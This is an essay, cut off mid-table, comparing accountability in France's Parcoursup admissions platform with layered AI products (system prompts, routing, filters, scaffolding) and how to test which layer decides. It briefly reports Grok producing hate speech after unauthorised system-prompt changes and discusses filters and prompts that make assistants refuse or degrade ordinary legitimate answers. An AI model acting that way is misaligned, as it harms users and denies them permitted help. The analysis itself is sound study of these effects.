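# Accountability in layered decision systems when the layer open to scrutiny is not the one that decides

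## How a layered system reaches a decision

France fills entry-level places in higher education through Parcoursup, an online platform created by a law of March 2018. School-leavers who want to go on studying can hardly avoid it. In 2025, some 980,000 people used it to apply to nearly 25,000 programmes, according to *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, a short parliamentary inquiry (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026). In 2026 there were 1,046,000 candidates, according to the platform's slides on the admission phase (Parcoursup, 2026).

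An application for admission passes through several components, or layers, in turn, and more than one of them can change the result. The deciding layer is the one where a change, with the others held fixed, most affects the outcome someone wants to examine. It may well differ from the layer the operator has opened to inspection. It often does in Parcoursup, where the state publishes the code that turns ranked lists into offers, but the rules that produce the lists stay mostly with the programmes.

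Products built on AI language models have a similar structure. They add hidden instructions, selection rules, search tools and filters to a trained network. These additions can change what a user receives, but published test results mostly describe the network alone.

### From a wish to an offer

A candidate lists programmes, without ranking them, and supplies a file of school marks and other documents. The platform passes the file to the programmes on the list, and none of them learns where else the candidate has applied. Roussel, Blaise and colleagues (2025) explain the reason for this secrecy in *7e rapport annuel au Parlement*, on behalf of the platform's independent ethics committee. A candidate who thinks a favourite programme is out of reach might put a safer one first. If the programmes knew this, the safer one would have reason to move the candidate up its list, and the favourite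 would have reason to move the candidate down, expecting a refusal.

Each programme then has a committee examine the files and rank the applicants. The programme's page on the platform shows general criteria, which the committee makes precise, including by deciding how much each element weighs. Committees with hundreds or thousands of files generally rely on a local algorithm, a calculation that sorts or ranks the applicants, and then review some files individually before settling the list.

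Roussel and colleagues consider "local algorithm" a misnomer. They argue that committees work like exam juries and that the spreadsheet has only replaced the pencil and the adding machine. This is a fair point about responsibility, since people chose the criteria and sign off the ranking. But the calculation is still a layer, because a formula that puts one applicant 40th and another 400th changes what happens to both, whoever typed it in.

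Programmes that the regulations class as selective, such as preparatory classes and two-year technical courses, can also refuse applicants outright, whereas a non-selective degree course must rank everyone. The refusal threshold is a second local rule, separate from the ranking. Roussel and colleagues estimate that in 2023 sought-after selective programmes left 12,500 places unfilled, 5% of their capacity, because they had ranked too few applicants.

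In 2026 the committees' lists reached the platform on 20 May. Once the lists arrive, the national algorithm first adjusts them for quotas set by the rectors, who head the regional education authorities. Rectors set a minimum share of scholarship holders for each programme. For oversubscribed non-selective programmes, they also cap the share of candidates from outside the education district. The adjusted list is the call order, the sequence in which offers go out.

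The software builds the call order one place at a time. Suppose it is filling place *k* and has already called *b* scholarship holders, with a required minimum share of *q*. If *b/k* is smaller than *q*, place *k* goes to the highest-ranked remaining scholarship holder. Otherwise it goes to the highest-ranked remaining candidate. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Document de présentation des algorithmes de Parcoursup* (2021) gives an example with 20 candidates and a minimum of 25%. A committee has ranked its three scholarship holders 3rd, 7th and 17th, and the call order moves them to 1st, 5th and 9th.

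The same document gives a limit on how far a candidate can fall. Where the scholarship quota is the only one in force, a candidate without a scholarship whom the committee ranked *r*th drops no lower than 1 + ⌊*r*/(1 − *q*)⌋ (the half-brackets mean rounding down). With a 10% minimum, the candidate ranked 100th ends up 112th at worst. Courbon and Gumbs accordingly describe the adjustment as marginal, while Roussel and colleagues say it can change a committee's ranking noticeably. Both descriptions can hold, because a drop of twelve places doesn't matter to a candidate near the top but can push one just above the cutoff below it.

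The platform sends offers in call order. Its target for each programme is the programme's capacity multiplied by an overbooking factor that the programme chooses. A programme with 20 places and a factor of 1.2 therefore starts with 24 offers. Each day the platform counts the candidates who currently hold an offer and sends enough new offers to reach the target. When a candidate refuses, the next one in the call order receives an offer.

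A Parcoursup booklet for candidates (2026) follows one of them, Sophie, through this stage. She ranks 30th of 400 for a programme with 20 places, so she is tenth on the waiting list when the first offers go out on 2 June. Two days later, nine of the first twenty candidates have refused their offers, and three of the nine people ahead of her on the waiting list have withdrawn. Sophie gets one of the nine new offers because of these other candidates' choices, while her rank stays the same.

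Candidates still on waiting lists eventually rank their remaining wishes, but the programmes never see this ranking. In 2026 candidates had from 5 to 8 June to put their wishes in order. From then on, an offer for one wish deleted every wish ranked below it.

The state publishes the code for Parcoursup's call order and daily offers, but not for the rest of the platform. The deputy Latombe asked about the rest in *Vulnérabilités et manque de transparence de Parcoursup*. The ministry replied in March 2024 that everything affecting admission decisions was already public. It said it was withholding the remainder, which includes links to other state systems, for security reasons.

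The reply is accurate for the software the ministry runs. But as Roussel and colleagues stress, the national algorithm never has access to a candidate's file. It doesn't need the file, because it works from wishes, finished rankings, quotas and capacities. Its code therefore can't show how much a maths mark counted. The committees' ranking keys would show this, but Courbon and Gumbs found them hard to inspect and often more extensive than the published criteria.

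### Three candidates for two places

An invented example shows how the weights can affect the decision. A programme has two places and three applicants, and its committee considers only marks in maths and French, both out of 20. Candidate A has 16 in maths and 10 in French, B has 12 and 15, and C has 14 and 12.

| Weight on maths / French | A | B | C | Offers go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 14.2 | 12.9 | 13.4 | A and C |
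| 55 / 45 | 13.3 | 13.35 | 13.1 | B and A |
| 30 / 70 | 11.8 | 14.1 | 12.6 | B and C |

In the bottom row, B receives an offer instead of A, although the files and the national algorithm are the same as in the top row. In both cases, the algorithm sent offers to the first two names on the list it received.

The middle row is there because the effect is easy to underestimate. If *w* is the weight on maths, from 0 to 1, the scores are 10 + 6*w* for A, 15 − 3*w* for B and 12 + 2*w* for C. Above a weight of 60% B misses out, between 50% and 60% C does, and below 50% A does. Each candidate loses under some weighting that a reasonable committee could defend. If the programme is selective and has a cut-off of 12 in French, A is out whatever the weights.

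The published layer can also change the result. Under the 70/30 weighting, A and C get the offers. But if B holds a scholarship and the rector has set a 10% minimum for scholarship holders, the rule puts B at the top, because no scholarship holder has been called yet. A comes next, and C loses the place. Small numbers exaggerate this effect, because moving one person to the top of the list uses up half the places here but would use up only 0.5% of them in a programme with 200.

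Even so, the national algorithm also affects who receives an offer. *Parcoursup* (2026), published by RTL in October 2026, reports on a note from the Institut des politiques publiques, a French research institute. The note found that some programmes miss their scholarship quotas while certain candidates receive "excessive priority", and it proposes adjusting the priorities as offers go out and replies come in. At least in the 2021 description, the software computes the call order once, before the first offer. It guarantees a share of scholarship holders among the candidates called, but cannot guarantee one among those who enrol, since anyone may refuse an offer.

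Which layer decides therefore depends on the question. If A wants to know why B got in, the deciding layer is the committee's weighting. If someone asks whether poorer students receive enough offers, the quotas and the published code matter a good deal, and only a test that varies one layer at a time could show how much.

### One request through an AI product

In an AI product, the model is only the trained network that produces text or actions from an input. The deployed system is the model together with every other layer that shapes what users receive. People use the deployed system even when they believe they are "talking to the model", because other software processes their input first.

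In another invented case, a tenant asks a housing charity's chat assistant whether the landlord may keep the deposit to pay for repainting.

Before the question reaches any model, the software puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a set of instructions from the developer or the deployer (the organisation that offers the product to users), and users usually cannot see it. The charity's system prompt might restrict answers to tenancy matters, require a referral to a human adviser in any dispute over money, and ask for short replies. A system prompt can therefore change an answer's subject matter, tone and length, and which questions are refused.

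The system prompt also outranks the user. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes the order of priority that developers intend models to follow: the system prompt, then the user's message, then material from tools, such as web pages. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the system prompt should prevail. Different parties can write instructions at different levels, so the charity's text may rank below rules from the model's developer that the charity cannot change.

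The next step is model routing, which determines which model answers. A router might send the tenant's question to a small, cheap model because the question is short, and send a longer account of the same dispute to a larger, slower one. Routing changes how competent the answering model is, so two tenants with the same problem could get answers of different quality because one wrote three more sentences, and neither would know.

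The chosen model produces either a finished reply or a request to look something up. Tool routing determines which search engine, database or other program handles that request. A search of the open web can return different rules from a search of current tenancy law, perhaps those of another country. The model then writes a fluent answer from whichever rules it received.

Scaffolding is the software that runs the model. It supplies the context, calls the tools, stores the memory and acts on the outputs. It determines how many search results go into the input, whether last week's conversation is included, and how many times the model may retry after a failure. It can also change the effect of a reply. One scaffold might show a tenant a draft letter to the landlord for approval, while another might email the same draft without asking.

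Last, the draft may pass through a filter, a separate check that can block, alter or redirect an input or an output. The filter is often a small model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. A filter tuned to catch legal advice could replace a correct answer about deposits with a stock apology. Some products instead hand the flagged request to a fallback model, which is usually less capable. The tenant then still gets an answer, but a worse one, and the screen may not show that the request was redirected.

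If the charity's assistant searches an out-of-date database, its answer may be that the landlord can keep the tenant's money, although the current rule is the opposite. The model has not changed, just as the national algorithm had not changed when B displaced A. Such effects have also occurred in practice. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, adopted racist personas and produced hate speech. xAI attributed this to unauthorised changes to the system prompt, according to Neumann and colleagues.

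The layers and their order vary by product. Filters can check input as well as output, scaffolding can call the model dozens of times, and a simple product may have no router. The two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Role | Parcoursup | AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules, set before the case arrives | Committee's criteria, weights and cut-offs; rectors' quotas | System prompt |
| Choice of who or what handles the case | The candidate's own list of wishes | Model routing, tool routing |
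| Judgement on the individual case | Committee, usually with a local algorithm | Model |
| Correction afterwards | Quota adjustment | Filter, fallback |
| Carrying the result out | Daily offers and candidates' replies | Scaffolding |
| Part most open to outsiders | Quota adjustment and daily offers | Model, through evaluations and documentation |

The bottom row shows that the two systems are open to scrutiny in nearly opposite parts. In Parcoursup, outsiders can inspect the process that follows the judgement, but the judgement itself is hard to see. In an AI product, outsiders can test the component that produces the judgement but know little about what surrounds it. Knowing which kind of layer is open in one system therefore doesn't help predict which is open in the other.

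### How an accountability gap arises

The accountability that matters for both systems is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question the explanation and impose consequences. All of these elements are necessary, because a published document that nobody can question provides only publicity, and a right to complain is of little use to someone who cannot find out what to complain about.

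An accountability gap exists when those entitled to an explanation or a remedy can examine one layer but not the one that decided. Candidate A is in that position under the 30/70 weighting. A can download the national code, run it on the committee's list and confirm that the offers rightly went to B and C, but this doesn't explain why the list had B first and A last.

Under French law, a candidate rejected by a selective programme has a month to ask it for the reasons, and can take a public programme to the administrative court within two months of the decision. The difficulty is in what the reasons must contain. When the deputy Pinel, in *Manque de transparence de Parcoursup*, asked whether the government would make the local algorithms public, the ministry answered in November 2020 that the law lets committees withhold some of their working documents, including any algorithmic processing,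 to protect the secrecy of their deliberations. Each institution only had to publish, after the admissions round, the criteria it had used and the extent to which it had used algorithms. The courts have had to consider how far that secrecy extends.

Responsibility for closing the gap is in dispute. The ethics committee has asked for clearer ranking and refusal criteria for eight years. Writing for the Société informatique de France, the French computing society, Alayrangues (2026), in *Parcoursup*, quotes a passage in which the committee places the duty on each programme, "not the national level". The society agrees that programmes must publish their criteria, but says the public authorities must make them do so. If the duty rests only on the programmes, a candidate with ten wishes may have to pursue ten bodies, and the platform's operator can truthfully say that it has disclosed its part.

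The government has since moved towards the society's view. On 26 October 2026 the Ministère de l’Éducation nationale's *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe* (2026) announced that every programme's criteria would be public and understandable from the 2027 round, and that a new system would replace Parcoursup in 2028. Publishing criteria would help A only if the weights were published too, because a criterion such as "marks in maths and French" is equally true of all three rows in the table of scores.

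The tenant's position is worse. Published evaluations of the model, even if sound, may have no bearing on an answer produced by an outdated database or an overly strict filter. The charity knows its own system prompt but may not know about a router or filter that its supplier operates. Neumann and colleagues observe that most providers keep system prompts confidential and that developers rarely report systematic tests of how those prompts affect a model's behaviour.

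People tend to blame the layer they have heard of. Staff at French secondary schools told the ethics committee how hard it can be to convince parents that the algorithm did not reject their child. Neumann and colleagues suggest that users of AI products may likewise attribute the effects of a choice in the system prompt to the model. Misplaced blame is a problem because it sends questions to people who can answer them honestly without explaining the decision.

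### Where the comparison is weak

Parcoursup has people in the deciding layer. The ministry insists that no committee may rank applicants by fully automatic processing, and a committee member can in principle be asked what he or she was thinking. An AI product, by contrast, may answer millions of requests without anyone reading one of them. No jury discussed the answer the tenant received, so there are no deliberations to disclose or keep secret.

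Statute also requires the ministry to publish Parcoursup's core code, gives rejected candidates a right to reasons, and provides for an independent committee that reports to Parliament every year. Most AI products are subject to no comparable rules. The grounds for secrecy differ too. French committees invoke the independence of academic judgement, while AI companies cite trade secrets and the risk that users who know the instructions will find ways around them. An argument that defeats one side's reasons may therefore not defeat the other's.

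The stakes also differ. Places are scarce, so an offer to B leaves one fewer for A, and A has an obvious reason to ask about B. A bad answer to one tenant takes nothing from the next. Tenants who receive a poor answer have no better one to compare it with, and many will never suspect that it was poor.

An AI product's answer is harder to check afterwards than a committee's ranking, which is fixed once the admission phase begins and which a court can request months later. The product can give two different answers to the same question within a minute, because most models generate text partly at random. Its operator can also rewrite the system prompt at any time, as xAI did several times in one week that July, so the system that produced the answer may no longer exist by the time the tenant complains.

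## What France's universities had to disclose about their ranking rules

When Parcoursup opened in 2018, a French act of October 2016 already set general rules for algorithms in government decisions. A public body that uses an algorithm to decide someone's case must tell that person and, on request, explain how the algorithm works. The explanation must cover how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used, the parameters and any weights applied to the person's case, and the operations it carried out. Public bodies must also publish the rules of their main decision-making algorithms online. Neither duty covers secrets that other laws protect. Even so, these duties would have given candidate A, who lost a place to B, a good claim to know how much maths and French had counted.

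The law that created Parcoursup took that claim away. Article L. 612-3 of the education code requires the state to publish the national algorithm but exempts the committees. To protect the secrecy of their deliberations, it treats both general duties as met as long as candidates know they may ask for the criteria and methods used on their own application and the educational reasons for the decision.

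The exemption began as a government amendment, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the official commentary on the court case that followed. The government based it on a 2016 ruling about juries by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The court had held that a jury's deliberations are secret because the jury is independent, and that this secrecy also covers papers the jury draws up beforehand.

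Some senators saw the problem immediately. Jacques Grosperrin, the Senate's rapporteur for the bill, wrote that the national code would probably be of "quite limited" interest, because the platform no longer ranked applicants, and that the real question was about the local algorithms. He tabled an amendment to have their characteristics disclosed. The minister, Frédérique Vidal, persuaded him to withdraw it by arguing that the government's text already met his demand. The courts later held that it did not. In a different bill a few weeks after the debate, the Senate deleted the exemption, but the Assemblée nationale restored it.

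### A students' union asks for the formulas

The Union nationale des étudiants de France (UNEF), a students' union, asked universities for their local algorithms and the source code behind them. UNEF says it wrote to every institution and none complied. The Université des Antilles did not reply, and its silence legally became a refusal on 18 August 2018. UNEF challenged the refusal before the Tribunal administratif de Guadeloupe (2019).

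Shortly before the hearing, CADA, the commission that gives opinions on access to public documents, had concluded that the exemption shut out third parties such as UNEF. It deplored this and encouraged universities to publish their methods anyway. It added that a candidate who asks must be able to learn the criteria, methods and reasons in full.

On 4 February 2019, the tribunal nevertheless ordered the university to hand over its algorithm. It held that the exemption limited what candidates could obtain but did not affect anyone else's ordinary right of access to public documents. A rejected candidate would thus have had a weaker right of access than a union, which was not a candidate. This reasoning was narrower than UNEF (2019) suggested when it presented the judgment as setting aside the secrecy of deliberations.

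The Conseil d'État removed this oddity on 12 June 2019, when it ruled against UNEF. It held that Parliament had replaced the ordinary right with a special one, open only to candidates and only for the criteria and methods applied to their own applications. The court also said that the university remained free to publish its algorithm, as long as this revealed no other protected secrets. A university that withheld its formula was therefore choosing to do so.

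UNEF had also sued the universities of Corsica and La Réunion and lost both cases in the lower courts. On appeal, it switched from disputing the exemption's meaning to challenging its constitutionality, through a procedure that lets litigants bring such challenges against laws already in force. The Conseil d'État found the question serious enough to refer it to the Constitutional Council in January 2020.

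### What the Constitutional Council decided

UNEF relied first on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to call every public official to account. It argued that the exemption denied both candidates and outsiders access to the algorithms, and that nothing, including the secrecy of juries' deliberations, justified this. It also argued that people could not effectively contest a rejection in court without knowing the rules behind it.

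The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) accepted UNEF's argument in principle but ruled mostly in the universities' favour. The Council held that Article 15 guarantees access to administrative documents, a right it had previously recognised only for public archives. Parliament may restrict this right in the general interest if the restriction is not disproportionate to its purpose. The Council accepted as legitimate Parliament's aim of protecting the committees' independence and the authority of their decisions. Parliament had considered that a committee using an algorithm cannot separate setting criteria from judging each application.

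In considering proportionality, the Council noted that committees do not have to use algorithms and may never base a decision on one alone. It then set out what different people could learn and when.

| Who is asking | Before the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate | The knowledge and skills expected; the general criteria | After a refusal, on request: the criteria and methods applied, including their order of importance and weights, and the educational reasons |
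| Anyone else | The same | Under the exemption as written, nothing; under the Council's condition, the criteria used and the extent of algorithmic processing |

The Council found only the empty cell in the bottom right of the table disproportionate. It upheld the exemption on the condition that it not be read as excusing institutions from publication. Once the national procedure ends, each institution must publish the criteria it used to examine applications, in a report if it chooses, and state how far it used algorithms in that examination.

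That condition does not cover weights. The Council mentioned them one paragraph earlier, among the things a rejected candidate can obtain, and even there it wrote only that the answer "may" include information about the criteria in the algorithm. The public gained no right to the source code, the coefficients or the cut-offs, and the committees' discussions of individual files stayed secret for everyone. A university could comply by publishing a list of its criteria and a sentence saying that it had used a spreadsheet to help.

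The Council briefly dismissed the complaint about the courts. It held that a candidate can ask a judge to review both a rejection and a refusal to release documents, and that the restriction does not make the challenge to a rejection ineffective. It did not explain how a candidate who suspects a wrong coefficient would know enough to challenge it.

UNEF announced that the Council had sounded "the end of opacity" and that universities would have to publish their algorithms after each round. This overstated the condition, which refers to criteria rather than algorithms, and the ministry took the narrower reading when it answered the deputy Pinel that November. Organisations of pupils, students, teachers and parents were still pursuing legal action over local algorithms in August 2022, according to L'Opinion's *Parcoursup, désincarnation et bataille juridique* (2022). A few months later, Le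 Monde's *Quels sont les critères de sélection de Parcoursup* (2023) reported that no candidate knew which coefficients applied to a given subject or to attendance.

### Whether choosing a formula is part of deliberating

UNEF's case depended on separating a committee's ranking rules from its judgement of each candidate. The Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that protects people's rights in dealings with public services, had made this argument most fully in January 2019. It reasoned that publishing the criteria and how a committee applies them does not reveal what the committee thought of any particular file. It also objected that giving candidates the weights individually, after a rejection, is too late to help them decide where to apply.

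Examinations work on this basis. Candidates commonly know how many points each question carries, and the examiners still mark in private.

An admissions committee may not work in that order. Suppose it starts with 70% for maths and 30% for French, looks at the first fifty names, finds that strong all-round pupils are missing, and changes the weights to 55/45. The new weights are partly a judgement on those applicants. Anyone who saw the successive versions of the spreadsheet could work out whom the committee had wanted to move up. This is a good reason to keep the drafts secret, and it lends some support to Parliament's view that committees cannot separate criteria from assessment.

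Protecting the secrecy of deliberations is a much weaker reason to withhold the final weights once the places have been allocated, because the weights show the outcome of the discussion but not who said what. Two legal commentators quoted by the Conseil constitutionnel, Alexandre Lallet and Pearl Nguyen Duy, had already criticised the 2016 ruling on similar grounds. They could not see how releasing a jury's criteria after the results could really damage its independence. Secrecy is also a weak reason when a committee sets up its spreadsheet before opening the files, or reuses last year's. The Council did not distinguish between these cases.

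The Cour des comptes challenged the comparison with juries itself, observing that a jury is sovereign, whereas an admissions committee makes proposals and the head of the institution decides.

The government's other main argument was that a person always intervenes. In June 2018, ruling on a data-protection law, the Council had held that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm whose workings it cannot disclose. Local algorithms can therefore stay secret only because committees also assess the applications themselves. If that assessment became a formality, the secrecy would lose its legal basis.

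The number of files makes this a practical worry. The lycée Montaigne in Bordeaux received 2,935 applications in 2018 for 96 places in its scientific preparatory classes. Courbon and Gumbs calculate that one person would need 489 hours to read them at ten minutes a file. They also mention the law degree at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, which had to rank more than 19,000 candidates for 745 places. At the same pace, reading those files would take about 3,170 hours. Twenty people sharing the work would each need four and a half weeks of full-time reading, on top of their teaching, within a period of about two months.

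In January 2020 the platform's ethics committee wrote that the law obliges committees to examine files individually and so forbids automatic ranking. Five years later its members said that committees gave personal attention to "certain" files after a spreadsheet had sorted them all. The practice may still be lawful, since the Council required an appraisal of the applications' merits without setting a minimum. But it involves less individual review than the word "deliberation" suggests, especially for an applicant the spreadsheet ranked 6,000th.

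### Why a list of criteria does not give the ranking

Suppose that a programme does exactly what the Council required and publishes its criteria. If it ranks by weighted average, one applicant beats another when

*w*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁) + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂) + … > 0,

where *x* and *y* are the two applicants' marks on each criterion and *w* is the weight of that criterion. If the first applicant has the better mark on every criterion, the sum is positive whatever the weights, and the list alone is enough to tell who comes first. For every other pair, the answer depends on the weights.

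As the weight on maths rises from 0 to 100%, the order of candidates A, B and C from the earlier example changes from B-C-A to B-A-C at 50%, to A-B-C at about 56%, and to A-C-B at 60%. A university could therefore truthfully list its criteria as "maths and French" and still rank them in any of four of the six possible orders. With two criteria, each pair of applicants can change places at most once as the weight changes, so *n* applicants allow up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + 1 orders, or 4,951 for a hundred applicants.

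Published weights help explain a ranking, but they can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose that school results count for 60% of the score and motivation for 15%. Suppose also that marks for results typically lie 3 points above or below the average, while the committee gives nearly everyone about 14 out of 20 for motivation, with a typical difference of half a point. A typical difference in results then moves the score by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, while a typical difference in motivation moves it by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 points. Results therefore affect the score 24 times as much as motivation, although their published weight is only four times as large.

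A list of criteria alone also leaves out cut-offs. Someone who sees "French" on the list cannot tell whether a mark of 11 lowers an applicant's rank by a few places or gets the applicant rejected before anyone reads the file.

A candidate could understand a rejection without seeing other people's files. With the coefficients, the cut-offs, the method for turning teachers' comments into numbers and the score of the last person offered a place, the candidate could calculate their own score and see how far it fell short. If committee members moved someone up or down after reading the file, the calculation would not show it, so the written reasons would have to explain the change. These disclosures would not reveal other applicants' marks or the committee's discussions.

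### What is known of the rules in use

The ministry offers committees a spreadsheet for sorting applications, which the ethics committee described in its January 2020 report. Some columns hold marks from school reports and the baccalauréat, to which the programme attaches coefficients. Others draw on the "fiche Avenir", a form that the applicant's teachers fill in. A compulsory column holds a mark that the programme's committee gives after examining the file. Members can also fill in a missing mark or raise one by hand if they leave a short comment. Half of all programmes used the spreadsheet in 2019, and the rest were free to use another tool or none. How much the committee's mark affects the ranking depends on its coefficient and on how much those marks vary between applicants.

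The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, reported on practice in *Un premier bilan de l'accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2020), published in February 2020, five weeks before the Constitutional Council ruled. The auditors found that the expectations published for candidates did not always match the settings that committees finally used, and that committees increasingly relied on software for a first ranking. They wanted the algorithms behind these first rankings published and the exemption repealed. AEF info, an education news agency, reported that the auditors also found that committees rarely took account of applicants' statements of their plans, though many applicants had presumably put more work into that statement than into any other part of the file.

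In *Opacité et caractère arbitraire des algorithmes de la plateforme Parcoursup*, the deputy Valentin quoted the auditors, who had called the committees' workings "nebulous". She added that some committees had admitted drawing lots between applications too alike to separate. Parcoursup had replaced a platform whose use of lots had caused an outcry. Valentin asked the government in June 2021 to publish the local algorithms, but her question lapsed a year later when the parliamentary term ended.

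The applicant's school has caused more argument than any other input. Committees can see it, and some used it in their ranking. According to AEF info's *L'Unef, le Snesup-FSU, le SAF, l'UNL et la FCPE vont de nouveau* (2020), the auditors thought their findings supported hiding the school's name and replacing it with a more objective measure that Parcoursup could calculate. The university presidents' conference (CPU) responded to the audit as a whole in *Rapport de la Cour des comptes sur la loi ORE* (2020) and reaffirmed its confidence in the teaching teams.

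The disagreement had changed little by 2026. Heads of institutions and ministry officials told the deputies Courbon and Gumbs that seeing the school's name lets programmes give extra points to pupils from partner schools in poorer areas. Parents' federations and teachers' organisations feared that committees would penalise pupils for their school's reputation, and the two deputies sided with them. The ethics committee would also hide the name, but only after schools have made their marking consistent. A coefficient attached to the school can favour partner schools or penalise those with weaker reputations, and an outsider would have to see its value for each school to know which.

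The ministry's spreadsheet also uses a pupil's marks without the class average, so it treats a 14 in a class averaging 9 the same as a 14 in a class averaging 15. The deputies regret this and would offer committees an alternative that measures the gap between a pupil's marks and the class average.

Little research examines individual formulas. *Sélectionner pour mieux régner* (2025), published in the French journal *Multitudes*, compares three local algorithms to find out how the rankings come about and how much freedom the teachers in charge have. It treats the algorithms as part of social selection at university entry. Unlike national statistics, such a comparison can trace how a choice in a spreadsheet affects applicants, but three cases among some 25,000 programmes are too few to show how common any practice is.

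The ethics committee, the Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master, takes a more favourable view. Its *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2026) maintains that programmes' ranking methods do not discriminate by social or geographical origin. The committee says disadvantaged school-leavers enter prestigious programmes less often because fewer of them apply and fewer accept the offers they get. This evidence concerns the platform as a whole, so some programmes could still favour certain schools while others penalise them. Only the formulas could settle whether they do.

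### From undisclosed weights to doubtful ones

The ministry carried out the Council's condition by requiring every programme to publish an annual report on how it had analysed applications. In October 2025, more than five years after the ruling, the regional guidance service was still reminding institutions in *Mémo n°7* (DRAIO des Hauts de France, 2025) that each programme had to publish its criteria and its use of algorithms.

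Not all programmes comply. According to the Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master, 73% of programmes in the 2025 round supplied a report. Another 3% had not taken part the year before, and 12% were apprenticeship programmes that do not examine applications. The remaining 12%, or roughly 3,100 programmes, had no report and no evident reason for not supplying one. The reports vary in detail. The committee wants penalties for programmes that fail to provide a report.

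It also credits the platform with providing better information about past results. A candidate can now read, for example, that a popular law degree "regularly" made offers to applicants averaging above 14 and "rarely" to those averaging 12. This information helps candidates judge their odds but does not disclose the rule for the current round, and two quite different formulas could have produced the same pattern.

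The programmes' pages now also show weights, which the Council had not required. On the pages Courbon and Gumbs describe, school results might count for 60%, personal qualities for 4%, and activities outside school for 2%. The pages divide each heading into finer criteria and label these on a four-step scale from "complementary" to "essential". If committees followed these figures, much of UNEF's complaint would have been answered. But the committees supply both the figures and the real ranking, and they are responsible for making the two match.

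The two deputies doubted that the displayed criteria matched the rules used to rank applicants. They found that the rules often go beyond those criteria, and they describe a case in which a displayed criterion seems not to have been applied. A rejected applicant asked a selective programme for its reasons. Judging by the reply, the programme appeared to have used only school marks, with a coefficient for each subject, although its page gave motivation a weight of 15% and called it "essential". The deputies fear that committees with very many files make their first cut on marks alone and apply the other criteria only to the applicants who remain. If so, the displayed weights would be accurate only for those remaining applicants.

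This is a single case that someone brought to the deputies' attention, and the deputies give no figure for "often". But the auditors had found a similar mismatch six years earlier, and their remark about personal statements fits the same pattern. Outsiders cannot measure how widespread the pattern is without the formulas.

Cut-offs remain the least visible part of the ranking rules. The ethics committee complains that selective programmes do not give the simple criteria they use to reject applicants in their reports, though the ministry expressly asks for them in its guidance. Courbon and Gumbs did find some reports that mentioned grounds for elimination, including "the algorithmic rank obtained". Applicants can learn from this that a threshold exists, but not what they need to clear it.

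The deputies proposed that programmes publish the algorithms they use for the first ranking, state at which stage each criterion counts, and display on their pages any criteria that eliminate applicants. They also suggested a shared library of local algorithms for other programmes to reuse. They wanted all this to respect the secrecy of deliberations, so they were treating the first ranking as separate from the deliberation, as the Défenseur des droits had in 2019. Parliament had declined to make that separation in 2018.

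The ministry had until then defended the information it already displayed. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, it cited a 2024 opinion poll in which 68% of pupils said that the programmes' pages had helped them understand the criteria. The poll could not test whether committees had used those criteria.

The government's October 2026 promise for the 2027 round goes further but, like the Council's 2020 condition, it concerns criteria. The deputies had also asked for the first-ranking algorithms, which programmes could still lawfully withhold when the mission reported in February.

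## Testing which layer decides the outcome

If a programme released its formula, candidate A could test which layer decides by rerunning the ranking with different weights, keeping the files and quotas the same, and checking whether the offers changed. The same approach works for an AI product, but it is harder because the product's answers vary from run to run and the investigator usually controls only some of the layers.

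### The steps in order

The investigator starts by defining the outcome in terms that two people would apply the same way. "Too cautious" is too vague, but anyone can count replies that leave the question unanswered. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Dual Standards*. They put 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini, both in the consumer apps and through the API (application programming interface), which other software uses to send requests to a model. They asked several judges which reply held back more. For ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the app's reply in 78% of pairs, GPT-4o in 18%, and two human annotators in 3%. All of them found more restraint in the app than in the API, but the size of the difference depended mostly on the judge.

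Next comes a list of the layers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide a chat app into nine:

- handling of the input
- account checks and routing
- the user's settings and history
- the provider's hidden instructions
- sampling and reasoning settings
- the serving hardware and software
- the model's weights
- tools
- processing of the output before display

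Such a list depends on how much of the system its compiler can see. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out that a content-moderation service looks like one component from outside, while its owner sees a model, several filters and a queue for human review. Testing the service as a unit can show that it decides the outcome, but not which part of it does.

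The investigator then sends the same set of requests under every condition. The kinds of request matter as much as the number, because a filter for legal advice will have no effect on questions about opening hours, however many are sent.

The investigator changes one layer, leaves the others as they are, and compares the results. They can switch a filter off, but they can only replace a model with another model, so the model's measured effect always depends on the replacement.

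Changing one layer at a time is not enough, because some effects appear only when layers change together. Suppose candidate B holds a scholarship, the quota is in force and the committee uses the 30/70 weighting. If only the quota is removed, B still gets a place on marks. If only the weighting changes, to 70/30, the quota still puts B first. If both change, B loses the place. Someone who tested each layer separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

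Each condition also needs repeated runs, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even when its "temperature" is set to zero, which is meant to remove the randomness from its choice of words. At that setting, GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate a pseudo-scientific claim in 6 of 20 runs and gave it a score in the other 14 (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*). In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent open-ended prompts to four chat apps three times each, and the three replies received the same label in only 76% of cases.

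The conditions should run at the same time, because a provider may change the product during the test without announcing it. Wang and colleagues waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question in all of them within seconds.

### A worked example with refusals

Suppose the housing charity wants to know why its assistant refuses so many questions. Its supplier agrees to run tenants' questions with and without the charity's system prompt, and with and without the supplier's filter. Each condition gets 500 independent runs. The figures are invented.

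| System prompt | Filter | Refusals in 500 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
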